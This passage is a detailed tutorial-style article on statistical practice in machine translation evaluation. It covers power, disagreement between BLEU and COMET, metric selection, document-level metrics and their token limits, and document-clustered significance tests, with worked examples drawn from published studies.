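Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a real difference. It increases with the size of the difference and the size of the test set, and decreases with noise. Researchers usually aim for at least 80% power.

Suppose A's true leads over B on BLEU and COMET, averaged over all the texts they might ever translate, equal the gaps in the invented example. A new test set of 400 segments would then show a significant difference about 52% of the time under COMET and 14% of the time under BLEU. The difference would be significant under only one metric in 51% of such test sets if chance affected the two metrics independently, and in 38% if its effects on them were perfectly correlated.

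*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) warns against computing statistical power from an observed gap, because that gap is partly luck. The paper estimated how much power translation experiments had at the time. The researchers took four pairs of English-to-German models and measured how much the BLEU gap changed when they swapped the two models' translations of a single sentence. The swap had no effect for 9% to 19% of sentences, depending on the pair. They used the distribution of these changes to simulate test sets, ran a randomisation test on each one, and counted the significant results.

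A test set of 2,000 sentences had about 75% power to detect a difference of one BLEU point. The average settings behind that estimate imply a standard error of about 0.38 points. With that standard error, 2,000 sentences give only about 12% power to detect a gap of 0.3 points, and reaching 80% would take about 25,000. The standard error of 0.35 on 400 segments in the invented example is therefore optimistic, unless the systems are very similar or the segments are long. The estimate comes from one language pair and older models, but it suggests that researchers' test sets were too small to reliably detect many small BLEU gains.

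Low power also distorts significant results. In the invented example, BLEU needs an observed gap of at least 0.69 points to be significant on 400 segments, more than twice the true gap of 0.3, so every significant win for A would exaggerate its lead. In about 2% of significant results, B would score higher even though A is truly ahead. Card and colleagues point out that if researchers publish only significant results, these errors accumulate in the literature.

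COMET's p-value of 0.046 is also weaker evidence than it may seem. According to *Ten simple rules for good research practice*, a result with a p-value close to 0.05 has only about a 50% chance of being significant again if the study is repeated with the same design.

### Is the difference between the verdicts significant?

It is tempting to read a verdict disagreement as proof that COMET detects an improvement that BLEU misses. Gelman and Stern (2006) gave the general objection in the title of their article, *The difference between "significant" and "not significant" is not itself statistically significant*. A teaching article, *Banishing “Black/White Thinking”*, turns their numbers into a comparison of two drugs that help mice stay on a rotating rod:

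| Drug | Extra time on the rod | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 seconds | 10 | 0.012 |
| B | 10 seconds | 10 | 0.32 |

Drug A's effect is significant and drug B's is not. But the difference between the two effects is 15 seconds, with a standard error of √(10² + 10²), or 14.1. That gives a z of 1.1, so the data do not show that A works better than B.

Chance alone can produce a large gap between two p-values, not just a small one such as 0.049 versus 0.051. *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) calculates that two runs of the same experiment could easily give p-values of 0.005 and 0.2. Even so, researchers often conclude that two effects differ because only one is significant. *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences* cites an analysis of 520 neuroscience articles, which found this mistake in about half of those whose design called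 for a direct comparison of two effects.

The remedy is to compare the effects themselves, but this is harder with BLEU and COMET. Their gaps have different units, so subtracting 0.3 BLEU points from 0.004 COMET points is meaningless. The two metrics also score the same translations, so their errors are not independent, unlike those in the drug example.

Dividing each gap by its own noise solves the first problem. For paired scores, this measure is Cohen's d, the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. It equals z / √n, so the COMET effect is 0.10 and the BLEU effect about 0.043. (The BLEU figure is an equivalent worked out from the standard error.)

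The test then requires ρ, the correlation between the metrics' errors. The standard error of the difference between the two effects is roughly √(2(1 − ρ)/n). With 400 segments and a ρ of 0.5, it is 0.05, so the difference of 0.057 has a z of 1.14 and a p-value of 0.25. The difference would be significant only if ρ were above about 0.83, so the two results are compatible with equal standardised effects unless the metrics' errors are very strongly correlated.

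A less noisy metric has a larger Cohen's d for the same improvement. A significant difference between the BLEU and COMET effect sizes may therefore only mean that one metric is more sensitive. It would not show that the metrics disagree about which system is better.

Confidence intervals are more useful, because each keeps its metric's own units and gives the range of true gaps that fit the data. For the 400 segments, the 95% intervals are:

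- COMET: 0.0001 to 0.0079
- BLEU: −0.39 to 0.99

The BLEU result is consistent with a lead for A of almost a full point, no difference, or a small lead for B, so it is weak evidence for or against the COMET result. The COMET interval barely excludes zero, so the evidence from COMET is not strong either.

Another approach is to combine the metrics before testing. *Statistical multi-metric evaluation and visualization of LLM system predictive performance* (Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues, 2025) describes software that rescales each metric to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, averages the metrics for each text, and runs one paired test on the averages. In a simplified version that gives the BLEU and COMET differences equal spread and again takes ρ as 0.5, the invented example has a combined z of 1.65 and a p-value of 0.10.

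Combining the metrics into one result can hide a real conflict, because a system that gains on COMET and loses as much on BLEU would appear equal to its competitor. Ackerman and colleagues also provide a heatmap that shows such conflicts by colouring each metric's significant differences by direction. Their method needs a score for every text, so it would have to use sentence-level BLEU instead of the pooled score. They tested it on code completion, not translation.

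### Choosing a metric after seeing the results

Having two metrics gives researchers two chances to find a significant difference. If the systems are equally good and the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. A researcher who runs both tests and reports only the significant one therefore has almost twice the stated risk of a false alarm.

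In *What's in a p-value in NLP?*, Søgaard, Johannsen and colleagues (2014) also simulated a choice between a perfect metric and a distorted copy of it. They found a significant difference in 10.0% of 1,000 comparisons between identical systems, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. That rate is surprisingly high for two closely related metrics.

Correlation between the metrics lowers the risk of a false positive, but often not by much. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) simulated studies with two outcome measures correlated at 0.5 and found a false positive 9.5% of the time. That figure includes a third test, on the average of the two measures. The first two tests alone would give about 9%.

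These figures count false alarms in both directions, but an author usually wants to show that one particular system is better. Drug companies have the same aim for their drugs, and the FDA's guidance on trials with several outcomes, *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), counts only errors in the drug's favour. The risk of at least one such error is 2.5% with one outcome, about 5% with two independent outcomes and about 22% with ten. A translation paper that tries ten metrics could run a similar risk of a false win for its own system, though the risk would be lower if the metrics were correlated.

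Søgaard and colleagues also compared two real programs that label words by part of speech. The difference between them was significant on three of ten datasets under the usual metric, and on nine under at least one of three metrics. Some of those differences were probably real, because the metrics measured different things, such as accuracy on unfamiliar words. The experiment shows how easily an author can find a significant result by choosing among metrics, but it does not measure how many of the results were false.

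The simplest protection is to name the main metric before scoring anything and to report every metric afterwards. Simmons and colleagues wanted journals to require authors to list all the variables they collected. If a win on either metric would count as success, the threshold should be stricter, for example 0.025 for each of two tests. In the invented example, COMET's p-value of 0.046 would then not be significant.

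Søgaard and colleagues propose a significance threshold of 0.0025 even for a valid metric and representative data, based on their estimates of how often tests in the field give wrong results. More than a decade later, *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) still lists flexible evaluation choices as a reason the usual thresholds can be too lenient.

Researchers can instead require a significant win on both metrics. This needs no correction, because neither result is enough by itself, but it reduces power. In the invented example, both results would be significant on only 7% to 14% of test sets of 400 segments, although A really is ahead on both metrics.

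### Reading the two verdicts together

Tests on automatic scores alone carry no statistical guarantee about human preferences, as Gao and colleagues note. With that limit, a reader can draw these conclusions about systems A and B:

| BLEU and COMET results | What a reader may conclude | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Both significant, A ahead on both | A's lead on each metric is unlikely to be an accident of the texts | Whether the gaps are large enough for people to notice, and whether A used either metric in training or selection |
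| Both significant, with different systems ahead | The metrics reward different properties of the translations | Human ratings, because more text will not settle the question |
| One significant, A ahead on both | A leads on one metric, and the other result is compatible with that | Whether the authors chose the metric in advance, and how wide the other interval is |
| One significant, B ahead on the other metric | A leads on one metric, and the other result is undecided | Whether a larger test set turns this into a significant lead for B |
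| Neither significant | The tests have not separated the systems | Whether the intervals are narrow enough to rule out a gap that matters |

The width of the non-significant interval matters most when only one metric shows a significant difference. In the invented example, BLEU's interval runs from −0.39 to 0.99, so the test set is too small to show whether BLEU agrees with COMET. An interval from −0.05 to 0.15 would also include zero, but it would rule out all but a tiny BLEU difference. A's COMET lead would then need an explanation, such as A conveying the meaning better with the same word overlap, or COMET being biased in A's favour. Only human ratings could distinguish these two explanations.

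## Scoring a document longer than the metric can read

BLEU can score a text of any length, but COMET uses only the first 512 tokens of each text. The limit rarely matters for sentences and short paragraphs, but language models often translate a whole article or chapter in one request. Researchers then have to decide which parts of the output to score and what to compare them with, and those decisions can change which system ranks first.

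### BLEU on a whole document

Segment-by-segment BLEU only works if the output and the reference line up. A system that translates a whole document may merge two sentences or split one, and every later sentence is then compared with the wrong part of the reference. Document-level BLEU, or d-BLEU, avoids the need for sentence alignment by joining each document's output into one long segment, doing the same with the reference, and applying the usual formula.

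An omission lowers d-BLEU through the brevity penalty, which compares the length of the output with that of the reference. Suppose a system reproduces a 3,000-word reference exactly but leaves out 300 words. The penalty is e^(1 − 3000/2700), or 0.895, so the score is 89.5 instead of 100. If the system also adds 300 invented words, the lengths match and the penalty disappears, but about a tenth of the output doesn't match the reference, so the score is about 90. A reader who sees only the score cannot tell whether the system dropped a passage or replaced it with invented text.

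d-BLEU takes no account of where in the document a match occurs. If a system translates a 1,000-word text exactly as in the reference but puts the second 500 words before the first, the only n-grams that fail to match are the six that span the join. The score is 99.8.

Matches can also come from the wrong sentence. Take the reference "The minister arrived on Monday. The president left on Friday." and a translation that swaps the two people. Ignoring punctuation, the counts are:

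| | Counted sentence by sentence | Counted over the whole text |
|---|---|---|
| Single words | 8/10 | 10/10 |
| Two-word runs | 4/8 | 7/9 |
| Three-word runs | 2/6 | 3/8 |
| Four-word runs | 0/4 | 1/7 |
| BLEU | 35.9 | 45.2 |

Both sentences are false, yet every word counts as correct over the whole text because each name occurs somewhere in the reference. Long runs of words seldom match by accident, which limits the error. But names recur throughout a document, so a system that confuses two characters is penalized less under d-BLEU than under sentence-by-sentence scoring.

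### What COMET leaves out

COMET-22's limit of 512 tokens applies separately to the source, the output and the reference. In a text of 3,000 tokens, that covers the first 17%. A translation that stopped at token 512 would get the same score as one that continued to the end, and a page of invented text after that point would not lower the score.

An early omission distorts even the part that COMET processes. If a system skips 200 tokens near the beginning, the first 512 tokens of its output include material that the first 512 tokens of the reference do not, so COMET compares partly different passages.

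Other learned metrics have tighter or looser limits. CometKiwi's 512-token limit covers the source and the output together, which leaves roughly 250 tokens for each (Mrozinski, Kang and colleagues, 2025, *Quality Estimation Reranking for Document-Level Translation*). MetricX-24 allows 1,536 tokens for all its inputs combined.

Cutting off the text sometimes produces an obviously wrong score. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (Kim, Zouhar and colleagues, 2026) reports an xCOMET score of about 0.16 for whole documents, although the metric's scores for single segments usually lie between 0.5 and 0.9. The error is harder to notice with COMET-22, because a bad translation with a good opening can get a normal-looking score.

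### Cutting the output back into segments

The simplest way around the limit is to translate the document whole and score it in pieces. In *North Small Translate* (2026), a paper on a translation model from Cohere, the researchers joined two English texts from WMT25 into one source of about 9,900 words and had each system translate it in a single request, into nine languages. They cut the translations at the segment boundaries, scored the 85 pieces with xCOMET and averaged the results. Cohere's model came second to the online service DeepL.

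This works only if the output keeps the sentence boundaries. The translation system in *LOONG* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) numbers the sentences in each passage and instructs the language model to preserve the numbers. If the output does not line up, the system halves the passage and tries again, down to a single sentence if necessary. This guarantees the alignment, but it also means that the needs of evaluation affect how the system translates.

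If the output has no reliable boundaries, researchers have to align it afterwards. *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026) aligned excerpts of about 8,000 words paragraph by paragraph and skipped any pair of paragraphs that was too long for a metric. COMET and MetricX have different length limits, so their averages can cover different parts of the same book, and COMET's average leaves out more of the longest paragraphs.

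A cruder method pairs each source sentence with the output sentence in the same position. If the system merges sentences 3 and 4, source sentence 5 is compared with the translation of sentence 6, and the misalignment continues to the end. Mrozinski and colleagues used this method for their sentence-level scores, repeating the last sentence of the shorter text to make the counts equal. Scoring the whole text at once beat averaging these sentence scores in all their settings, but their texts averaged only 138 source tokens, so most of them fitted within the metric's limit.

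### Adding context: doc-COMET and SLIDE

Even correctly aligned sentences can be impossible to judge alone. *SLIDE* (Raunak, Post and Kocmi, 2023) gives the example "I need my hat. Where is it?" In German, "it" has to be *er*, because the word for hat is masculine. Without the first sentence, *er* looks like a mistake. The problem is worst for quality estimation, which works without a human reference, because a reference usually contains the right pronoun.

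Vernikos, Thompson and Mathur (2022), in *Embarrassingly Easy Document-Level MT Metrics*, deal with this by adding context to COMET without retraining it. Their method, doc-COMET, has four steps:

1. Put the two preceding source sentences in front of the source sentence.
2. Put the two preceding reference sentences in front of both the reference sentence and the output sentence.
3. Run the language model on each of these longer texts, so that the vectors for the current sentence reflect what came before.
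4. Discard the vectors of the added sentences, average the rest, and compute the score as usual.

They applied the same idea to three other metrics and compared system scores with MQM ratings from WMT 2021. The versions with context correlated better with the ratings in 18 of 24 cases. COMET's correlation rose from 0.772 to 0.802 on English-to-German news and fell from 0.628 to 0.513 on Chinese-to-English news. The researchers blame the fall on a bad reference, which annotators had rated only slightly above the best system. Without that test set, context helped in 17 of 20 cases, but the difference was statistically significant in only six.

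The evidence is stronger for pronouns. One test checked whether COMET's quality estimation version gave the correct German translation of "it" (*er*, *sie* or *es*) the highest score. The metric did so 48.4% of the time without context and 74.2% with context. When the noun that "it" referred to was in an earlier sentence, context raised accuracy from 40.9% to 72.6%.

The version of doc-COMET that uses a reference takes the context for the output from that reference, because a system's own earlier sentences may contain errors. If a system calls a character Chen in one sentence and Chan in the next, the metric never processes the two spellings together, so it can miss the inconsistency. Doc-COMET also still needs aligned sentences.

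SLIDE, short for "sliding document evaluator", moves a window of w sentences through the document s sentences at a time. A quality estimation metric scores each window as a single text, and SLIDE averages the scores. With 14 sentences and w and s both set to 6, it scores sentences 1–6 and 7–12, and the original version drops the last two. With s set to 1, there are nine windows, and the middle of the document counts more than its ends because the seventh sentence appears in six windows and the first in only one.

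Raunak and colleagues tested SLIDE on 274 pairs of WMT 2022 systems that had MQM ratings. CometKiwi put 77.0% of the pairs in the same order as the annotators when it scored single sentences and 84.3% when it scored six-sentence windows. COMET-22, which uses a reference, reached 83.9%. Adding context to COMET-22 hardly helped, presumably because the reference already resolved most ambiguities.

Larger windows run into the token limit again. This is the share of windows that exceeded 512 tokens and therefore lost their ends:

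| Sentences per window | English to German | English to Russian | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 4.5% |
| 6 | 6.2% | 5.7% | 19.5% |
| 8 | 24.3% | 24.2% | 43.3% |
| 10 | 38.3% | 38.3% | 64.1% |

Mrozinski and colleagues tested the same methods for choosing among candidate translations. With 32 candidates per text, choosing by SLIDE raised the score on BLEURT, an older learned metric, by 5.09 points on average. The gain was 2.34 points on texts of 512 to 1,024 source tokens. Doc-COMET's quality estimation version was among the weakest methods. The smaller gains on long texts are hard to interpret because BLEURT also has a 512-token limit, which may account for part of the decline.

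### Omission and addition: SEGALE

Sliding windows still rely on the output having the right sentences in the right order. In *Extending Automatic Machine Translation Evaluation to Book-Length Documents*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2025) designed a procedure for output that may omit passages or contain invented ones. They first used MetricX-24 to score several sentences joined together. When they removed one or two sentences from the system's output, or from the source and reference, the scores reflected the missing or extra text only weakly, even though the text fitted within the metric's length limit.

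Their procedure, SEGALE (segment, align and evaluate), works as follows:

1. A program splits the output into sentences.
2. A language model turns sentences and groups of sentences into vectors, and an alignment program pairs source and output passages with similar meanings. It can match one sentence to several, or leave a sentence unpaired at a fixed cost. SEGALE lowers that cost step by step and stops just before the program starts to reject good pairs.
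3. An existing metric scores each pair. Every unpaired sentence gets the worst possible score, which is 0 for COMET and 25 for MetricX.
4. SEGALE reports the average score and the share of unpaired sentences.

Suppose a system leaves out ten of 100 sentences and COMET averages 85 on the rest. SEGALE scores each missing sentence as 0, so its average is 76.5. If COMET scored the missing sentences as empty translations, at about 33 each, the average would be 79.8.

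To test the procedure, Wang and colleagues removed the sentence boundaries from WMT 2024 translations and checked how well the document scores followed human ratings. They measured this with Kendall's τ, a form of rank correlation. The comparison included the correct alignment and mwerSegmenter, an older tool that cuts the output wherever its words best fit the reference. These are the results with COMET, averaged over three language pairs:

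| Test set | Correct alignment | SEGALE | mwerSegmenter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original translations | 0.311 | 0.309 | 0.287 |
| 10% of output sentences removed | 0.352 | 0.349 | 0.218 |
| 10% of source and reference sentences removed | 0.385 | 0.353 | 0.351 |
| 10% of neighbouring source sentences merged | 0.310 | 0.307 | 0.261 |

SEGALE did almost as well as the correct alignment except when the output contained extra text. The results for removed sentences somewhat overstate its performance, because nobody had rated the artificial gaps. The researchers gave each gap a human score of 25, the worst value, and SEGALE's penalty follows the same rule. SEGALE also missed many omissions, leaving 5.8% of sentences unpaired when the true figure was 10%.

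Wang and colleagues then had seven open-weight language models translate a Chinese novel into English in pieces of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. Quality fell sharply for most models at 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, and the share of unpaired sentences rose. EuroLLM-9B summarised the 4,000-token pieces instead of translating them. Only Qwen2.5-72B stayed fairly stable, improving slightly up to 4,000 tokens.

The experiment covered one book and models from 2024, so it cannot show how well current systems handle long texts. It does show a kind of failure that ordinary COMET scoring would miss, because a fluent summary that covers the opening well could score highly on the first 512 tokens.

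### How the choice changes the winner

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *DOC2FRC*, had three large models translate chapters of Chinese web novels into English, with two chapters joined into each document. They scored the output with d-BLEU, with COMET-22 in sliding windows (d-COMET), and with GEMBA-DA, a prompt that has a language model rate a translation from 0 to 100:

| System | d-BLEU | d-COMET | GEMBA-DA |
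|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 22.85 | 81.06 | 94.26 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 21.73 | 81.25 | 93.92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.53 | 80.72 | 94.74 |

A different system wins on each metric. The gaps are small and the chapters come from only six novels, so the table is weak evidence that any of the three is the best system. A paper could still report only one metric and present its winner without mentioning the others.

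Two ways of computing BLEU on documents can also conflict. *DOC2FRC* includes a version of the 7-billion-parameter model Tower that the researchers trained further on whole documents. They used it to translate TED talks into English, either whole or in chunks of 256 to 512 tokens:

| Method | d-BLEU | ds-BLEU | d-COMET | GEMBA-DA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole document | 17.20 | 37.91 | 75.52 | 69.91 |
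| Chunk by chunk | 31.59 | 32.74 | 78.18 | 68.99 |

ds-BLEU scores each document separately and averages the results, while d-BLEU pools the counts, which gives long documents more weight. The difference matters when a model gets stuck and repeats a phrase. Suppose a system translates ten talks, each with 500 matching words. Nine outputs are 1,000 words long and the tenth runs to 10,000. The pooled word precision is 5,000/19,000, or 26%, but the average of the ten separate precisions is 45.5%. *DOC2FRC* reports a repetition rate of 13.6% for this model's whole-document translations of TED talks. The best chunk-based model had a rate of 1.1%.

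Readers therefore need both scores, because the low d-BLEU score is a sign of rare but severe failures, and the higher ds-BLEU score suggests that the model translated the typical talk better when given the whole talk at once.

*LOONG* reports a similar conflict between COMET and a language-model judge. When the model Qwen2.5-7B translated news commentary into English, translating sentence by sentence scored higher on document-level COMET than translating longer passages (82.1 to 80.2), but lower with the judge (78.4 to 79.6).

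*Fine-Grained and Multi-Dimensional Metrics for Document-Level Machine Translation* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) found that language models translated better when they received the entire document, but that BLEU often favoured sentence-by-sentence output. GPT-4 judged which translations were better, based on coherence, accuracy and fluency, so this is again a disagreement between automatic evaluators.

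### Whole documents or single sentences: the ChatGPT study

The Japanese–English study by Sutanto and colleagues compared the two ways of translating in 20 cases, with two ChatGPT models, two prompts and five datasets. The simple prompt contained only an instruction to translate, and the enhanced prompt also specified a field, a style and a tone. Besides BLEU and COMET, the researchers used a metric they call DA-BERT. The number of cases in which the whole-document translation scored higher depended heavily on the metric:

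| Metric | Simple prompt | Enhanced prompt | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 3 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 60% |
| COMET | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 100% |
| DA-BERT | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15% |

One of the COMET wins is a tie in the published figures, at 0.819 each.

BLEU's overall figure of 60% combines two different results. With the simple prompt, BLEU scores were mostly higher for single sentences. With the enhanced prompt, the sentence-by-sentence output probably strayed further from the reference, because the model applied the requested tone to each sentence without the surrounding text as context. ChatGPT-4 translated one sentence of a news story about someone tasting ramen and rice balls as "It's super tasty, big thumbs up from me!"

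The same sentence shows how context can help. The Japanese has no subject, and the reference uses "he". All four ChatGPT set-ups also wrote "he" when given the whole document, but when given only the sentence, three wrote "I" and one wrote "they". The sentence also contains the word *tai*, which can mean sea bream or Thailand. Only ChatGPT-4 with the enhanced prompt and the whole document translated it as the fish.

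The "DA" in DA-BERT stands for "difficulty-aware", not "discourse". *Difficulty-Aware Machine Translation Evaluation* (2021) describes it as a version of BERTScore, which uses a language model's vectors to match similar words in the output and the reference. DA-BERT gives more weight to reference words that few of the compared systems translated well. It doesn't check pronouns or consistency across sentences, so the 15% is not evidence that whole-document translations are less coherent. The weights also depend on which systems are in the comparison, so scores from different groups of outputs are hard to compare.

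COMET's 100% supports whole-document translation more clearly, but each dataset had five documents, averaging only 5 to 16 sentences. Professional translators rated some of the output with MQM, but they saw only whole-document translations of three texts, so their ratings cannot show whether translating whole documents is better.

### Do evaluators notice when a document is incoherent?

A good translation of a long text also has to be consistent, with names spelled the same way and characters speaking in the same way throughout. Kim and colleagues tested whether current evaluation methods detect inconsistency by comparing ordinary translated documents with documents they assembled from several systems' output.

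They used English-to-Korean translations from WMT25 by nine systems and a human translator, covering 23 documents of news, social media and fiction. Ten professional translators rated the segments with ESA under three conditions:

- SEG: one segment without its surroundings.
- DOC: a whole document translated by one system.
- MIX: the same document, with each segment's translation drawn at random from one of the systems.

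Each of 3,070 translated segments received two ratings per condition, for a total of 18,420. The annotators did not know that some documents were mixtures, but their instructions told them to mark inconsistent terms, names and levels of formality, and to lower the score for them.

Korean makes the mixtures easy to notice, because the verb at the end of a sentence shows how formal the speaker is being. One mixed passage moves from a plain style to a formal polite one and then to an informal polite one within three sentences. To check that readers notice such breaks, the researchers showed three raters 102 pairs of passages and asked them to choose the passage in each pair that read like the work of a single translator. They chose the coherent passage in 87.3% of cases (95% confidence interval 79.4% to 92.4%).

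The ESA scores did not reflect the difference:

| Measure | SEG | DOC | MIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 85.56 | 86.11 | 86.93 |
| Errors marked per rating | 2.36 | 2.31 | 2.37 |
| Major errors per rating | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Seconds per segment | 76 | 61 | 56 |

The mixed documents (MIX) scored slightly higher than the coherent ones (DOC). Kim and colleagues used an equivalence test, which assumes that two averages differ by at least a set margin unless the evidence shows otherwise. With a margin of three points, the test found DOC and MIX equivalent. That margin is wide, since several neighbouring systems in the study differed by less. The interval for the difference is more informative. It runs from 2.05 points lower for coherent documents to 0.04 points higher, so it allows for almost no bonus for coherence.

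The errors did not cluster at segment boundaries either. In every condition, about half of the marked errors were in the first or last fifth of a segment.

The system rankings are less conclusive. Annotators ordered five of the 45 pairs of systems differently under DOC and MIX, which gives a Kendall's τ of 0.778. The confidence interval, 0.539 to 0.911, includes values below 0.667, the minimum the researchers had set for agreement. Most of the reversed pairs had similar scores.

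Kim and colleagues also scored the documents with 14 automatic metrics and report that none distinguished coherent documents from mixed ones. This result was almost certain in advance for six of the metrics, including chrF, xCOMET and CometKiwi, because they score one segment at a time and so give a translated segment the same score in any document.

The most relevant results come from the eight metrics that process longer stretches of text. The difference between DOC and MIX was −0.28 points for d-BLEU, −0.0008 for doc-COMET on a scale from 0 to 1, and 0.0016 for SLIDE. FALCON's result is the most informative because it uses GPT-4.1 to judge a full document by nine criteria related to discourse. Its scores for the two differed by 0.04 points out of 100.

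The result for MetricX-24 on whole documents is weaker. The two versions differed by 0.63 and 0.69 points on a 25-point scale. Kim and colleagues tested them with a margin of 3, although they had set 0.5 for MetricX, and the versions would have failed at that stricter margin. They interpret the gap as favouring mixed documents, but that holds only if they reversed MetricX's scale, on which lower is better, before subtracting.

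Annotators did react to context in other ways. Their scores for isolated segments (SEG) explained 52% of the variation in the MIX scores but only 20% in the DOC scores. Kim and colleagues conclude that annotators used the context when it made sense and otherwise judged segments on their own. Random noise could also weaken the link between SEG and DOC scores, but annotators agreed with one another most about whole documents under DOC. Agreement was low everywhere, though, with a coefficient below 0.25, where 1 is perfect.

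The paper says that "what is blind is the protocol, not the annotator". The evidence supports the claim about the protocol better than the claim about the annotator. The raters in the 87.3% control were researchers, not the ten translators, and they saw two versions side by side and knew to look for consistency. The control shows that readers can detect the mixtures under those conditions, but the translators may have overlooked the breaks while rating, or noticed them and not lowered their scores.

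The study covers one language pair and one protocol, and MQM with explicit categories for inconsistency might give a different result. The two fiction texts supplied 44.6% of the ratings, and the mixtures disrupted only consistency, not content or sentence order. Within those limits, a high ESA average is poor evidence that a system keeps a long document consistent. If BLEU and COMET disagree about whether translating whole documents is better than translating single sentences, ESA ratings may not reflect consistency, the main advantage whole-document translation is supposed to have.

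*DOC2FRC* measures consistency more directly with the lexical translation consistency ratio, which takes words that recur in the reference and checks how the system translated each occurrence. If a name appears five times and the system spells it one way four times and another way once, the ratio is 0.8. In that paper, models trained on full documents had the most consistent terminology, although models trained on chunks usually scored highest on d-BLEU and d-COMET. A system that mistranslates a term the same way every time still gets a ratio of 1.

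## Significance tests on a few long documents

A test set of whole articles and chapters can contain hundreds of segments but only a few documents. The usual paired tests treat every segment as independent, but segments from the same document are not, so these tests make a system's lead look more certain than it is.

### What neighbouring segments share

An article usually has one author, one subject and one set of names and terms. If system A translates the vocabulary of a court ruling correctly and system B does not, A scores slightly higher on almost every paragraph about that ruling. The twentieth paragraph therefore adds much less information about the two systems than the first did.

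Pairing the scores does not solve this problem. Subtracting B's score from A's removes the difficulty that both systems face, but leaves whatever in the document favours one of them. In this invented test set, the differences within each document are similar:

| Document | A minus B on its three segments | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 4, 6 | 5 |
| 2 | −2, −1, −3 | −2 |
| 3 | 4, 3, 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 2, 1, 3 | 2 |

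System A leads by 2.25 points on average. A randomisation test that swaps the two systems' translations segment by segment has 4,096 arrangements. The gap is at least this large in 136 of them, so the p-value is 0.033. Swapping whole documents leaves only 16 arrangements, and the gap is at least as large in six of them, so the p-value is 0.375. A did better on three of the four documents, which is weak evidence that it is the better system.

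The usual bootstrap has the same flaw. Every test set it draws mixes segments from all the original documents, so the bootstrap cannot show how the result would change with different documents.

### The design effect

The design effect is the factor by which this dependence increases the variance of an average. For documents of equal length, it is:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Here m is the number of segments per document, and r is the correlation between the score differences of two segments in the same document. The formula comes from adding up the m differences in a document, each with variance s². If the differences were independent, their sum would have variance ms². But each difference also has covariance rs² with each of the other m − 1, so the variance of the sum is ms² × (1 + (m − 1)r).

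If r is 0, the design effect is 1 and the usual test is correct. If r is 1, the design effect is m, and each document counts as a single observation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a paper on testing language models, recommends clustered standard errors, which estimate the dependence within documents from the data. It describes them as a "sliding scale" between the two extremes.

In the earlier invented example, A led B by 0.004 on COMET over 400 segments. Suppose the segments come from 20 documents of 20 segments each, and r is 0.1:

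- The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1, or 2.9.
- The standard error grows by a factor of √2.9, from 0.002 to 0.0034.
- z falls from 2.0 to 1.17, and the p-value rises from 0.046 to about 0.24.

The 400 segments contain as much information as 138 independent ones (400/2.9). If the two systems were equally good, a test that treats the segments as independent would find a significant difference in about 25% of such test sets, instead of the intended 5%.

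r depends on which systems are being compared. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) estimated it for nine pairs of language models on exam questions from 14 subjects, with about 859 questions per subject. The median r was only 0.001, but the groups were so large that the median design effect was 1.88. For two pairs it was 6.7 and 31.5, because the gap between the models came mainly from particular subjects. These estimates are uncertain because there were only 14 groups, and questions in the same subject are much less closely related than sentences in the same document.

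The correlation may also weaken with distance. In *DOC2FRC*, Wang and colleagues measured how similar sentences are in meaning across four sets of documents. Similarity dropped sharply over the first few sentences and then declined slowly. This describes the texts, but score differences may behave the same way. If the correlation is 0.5 between neighbouring segments and halves with each further step, the design effect is 2.8 for 20 segments and never exceeds 3, however long the document. With a constant r of 0.1, it is 2.9 for 20 segments and 5.1 for 42. Long documents therefore increase the design effect most when a system's advantage lasts throughout, for example because its competitor uses the wrong level of formality.

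### The smallest possible p-value

A randomisation test that swaps whole documents cannot give a two-sided p-value below 2/2ⁿ, where n is the number of documents. This minimum is 0.0625 for five documents and 0.031 for six, so the test needs at least six documents to reach significance at the 0.05 level. The same limit applies to a test that swaps segments, with n as the number of segments.

The English source texts of WMT25 show how much this matters. The last column is the number of independent segments to which each domain would be equivalent if r were 0.1 and its documents were equally long:

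| Domain | Documents | Segments | Segments per document | Smallest p-value | Equivalent independent segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 14 | 94 | 6.7 | 0.0001 | 60 |
| Fiction | 2 | 85 | 42.5 | 0.5 | 17 |
| Speech | 62 | 62 | 1 | below 0.0001 | 62 |
| Social media | 9 | 91 | 10.1 | 0.004 | 48 |
| Dialogue | 26 | 52 | 2 | below 0.0001 | 47 |

With only two fiction documents, no difference between the systems could be statistically significant, however large. The two documents are also not fully independent, because both are chapters of the same story.

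Fourteen news articles are enough to compare two systems but barely enough to compare many. With 18 systems there are 153 pairs, and dividing the 0.05 threshold by 153 gives about 0.0003. To meet that threshold, one system would have to beat the other on every article, or on all but the one with the smallest difference.

Combining the domains does not remove the problem. When document lengths vary, m in the formula becomes the sum of the squared document lengths divided by the total number of segments, so the longest documents dominate. The four domains common to the English source texts have 332 segments in 87 documents, an average of 3.8 per document, but the weighted m is about 15.7. With r at 0.1, the 332 segments carry as much information as about 134 independent ones. Without the fiction chapters, the remaining 247 segments would carry as much as about 159. Adding the 85 fiction segments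 to a plain average over segments makes the overall score less precise, but without them the score would not cover fiction.

Kocmi and colleagues used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test at the 0.05 level for the official 2025 ranking. If that test treats segments as independent, some of the ranking's significant differences may be less certain than they look.

### Resampling whole documents

A better bootstrap draws whole documents. If a document comes up twice, all its segments count twice, and if it does not come up, none of its segments count. The researcher does not need to know r, because the segments of a document stay together.

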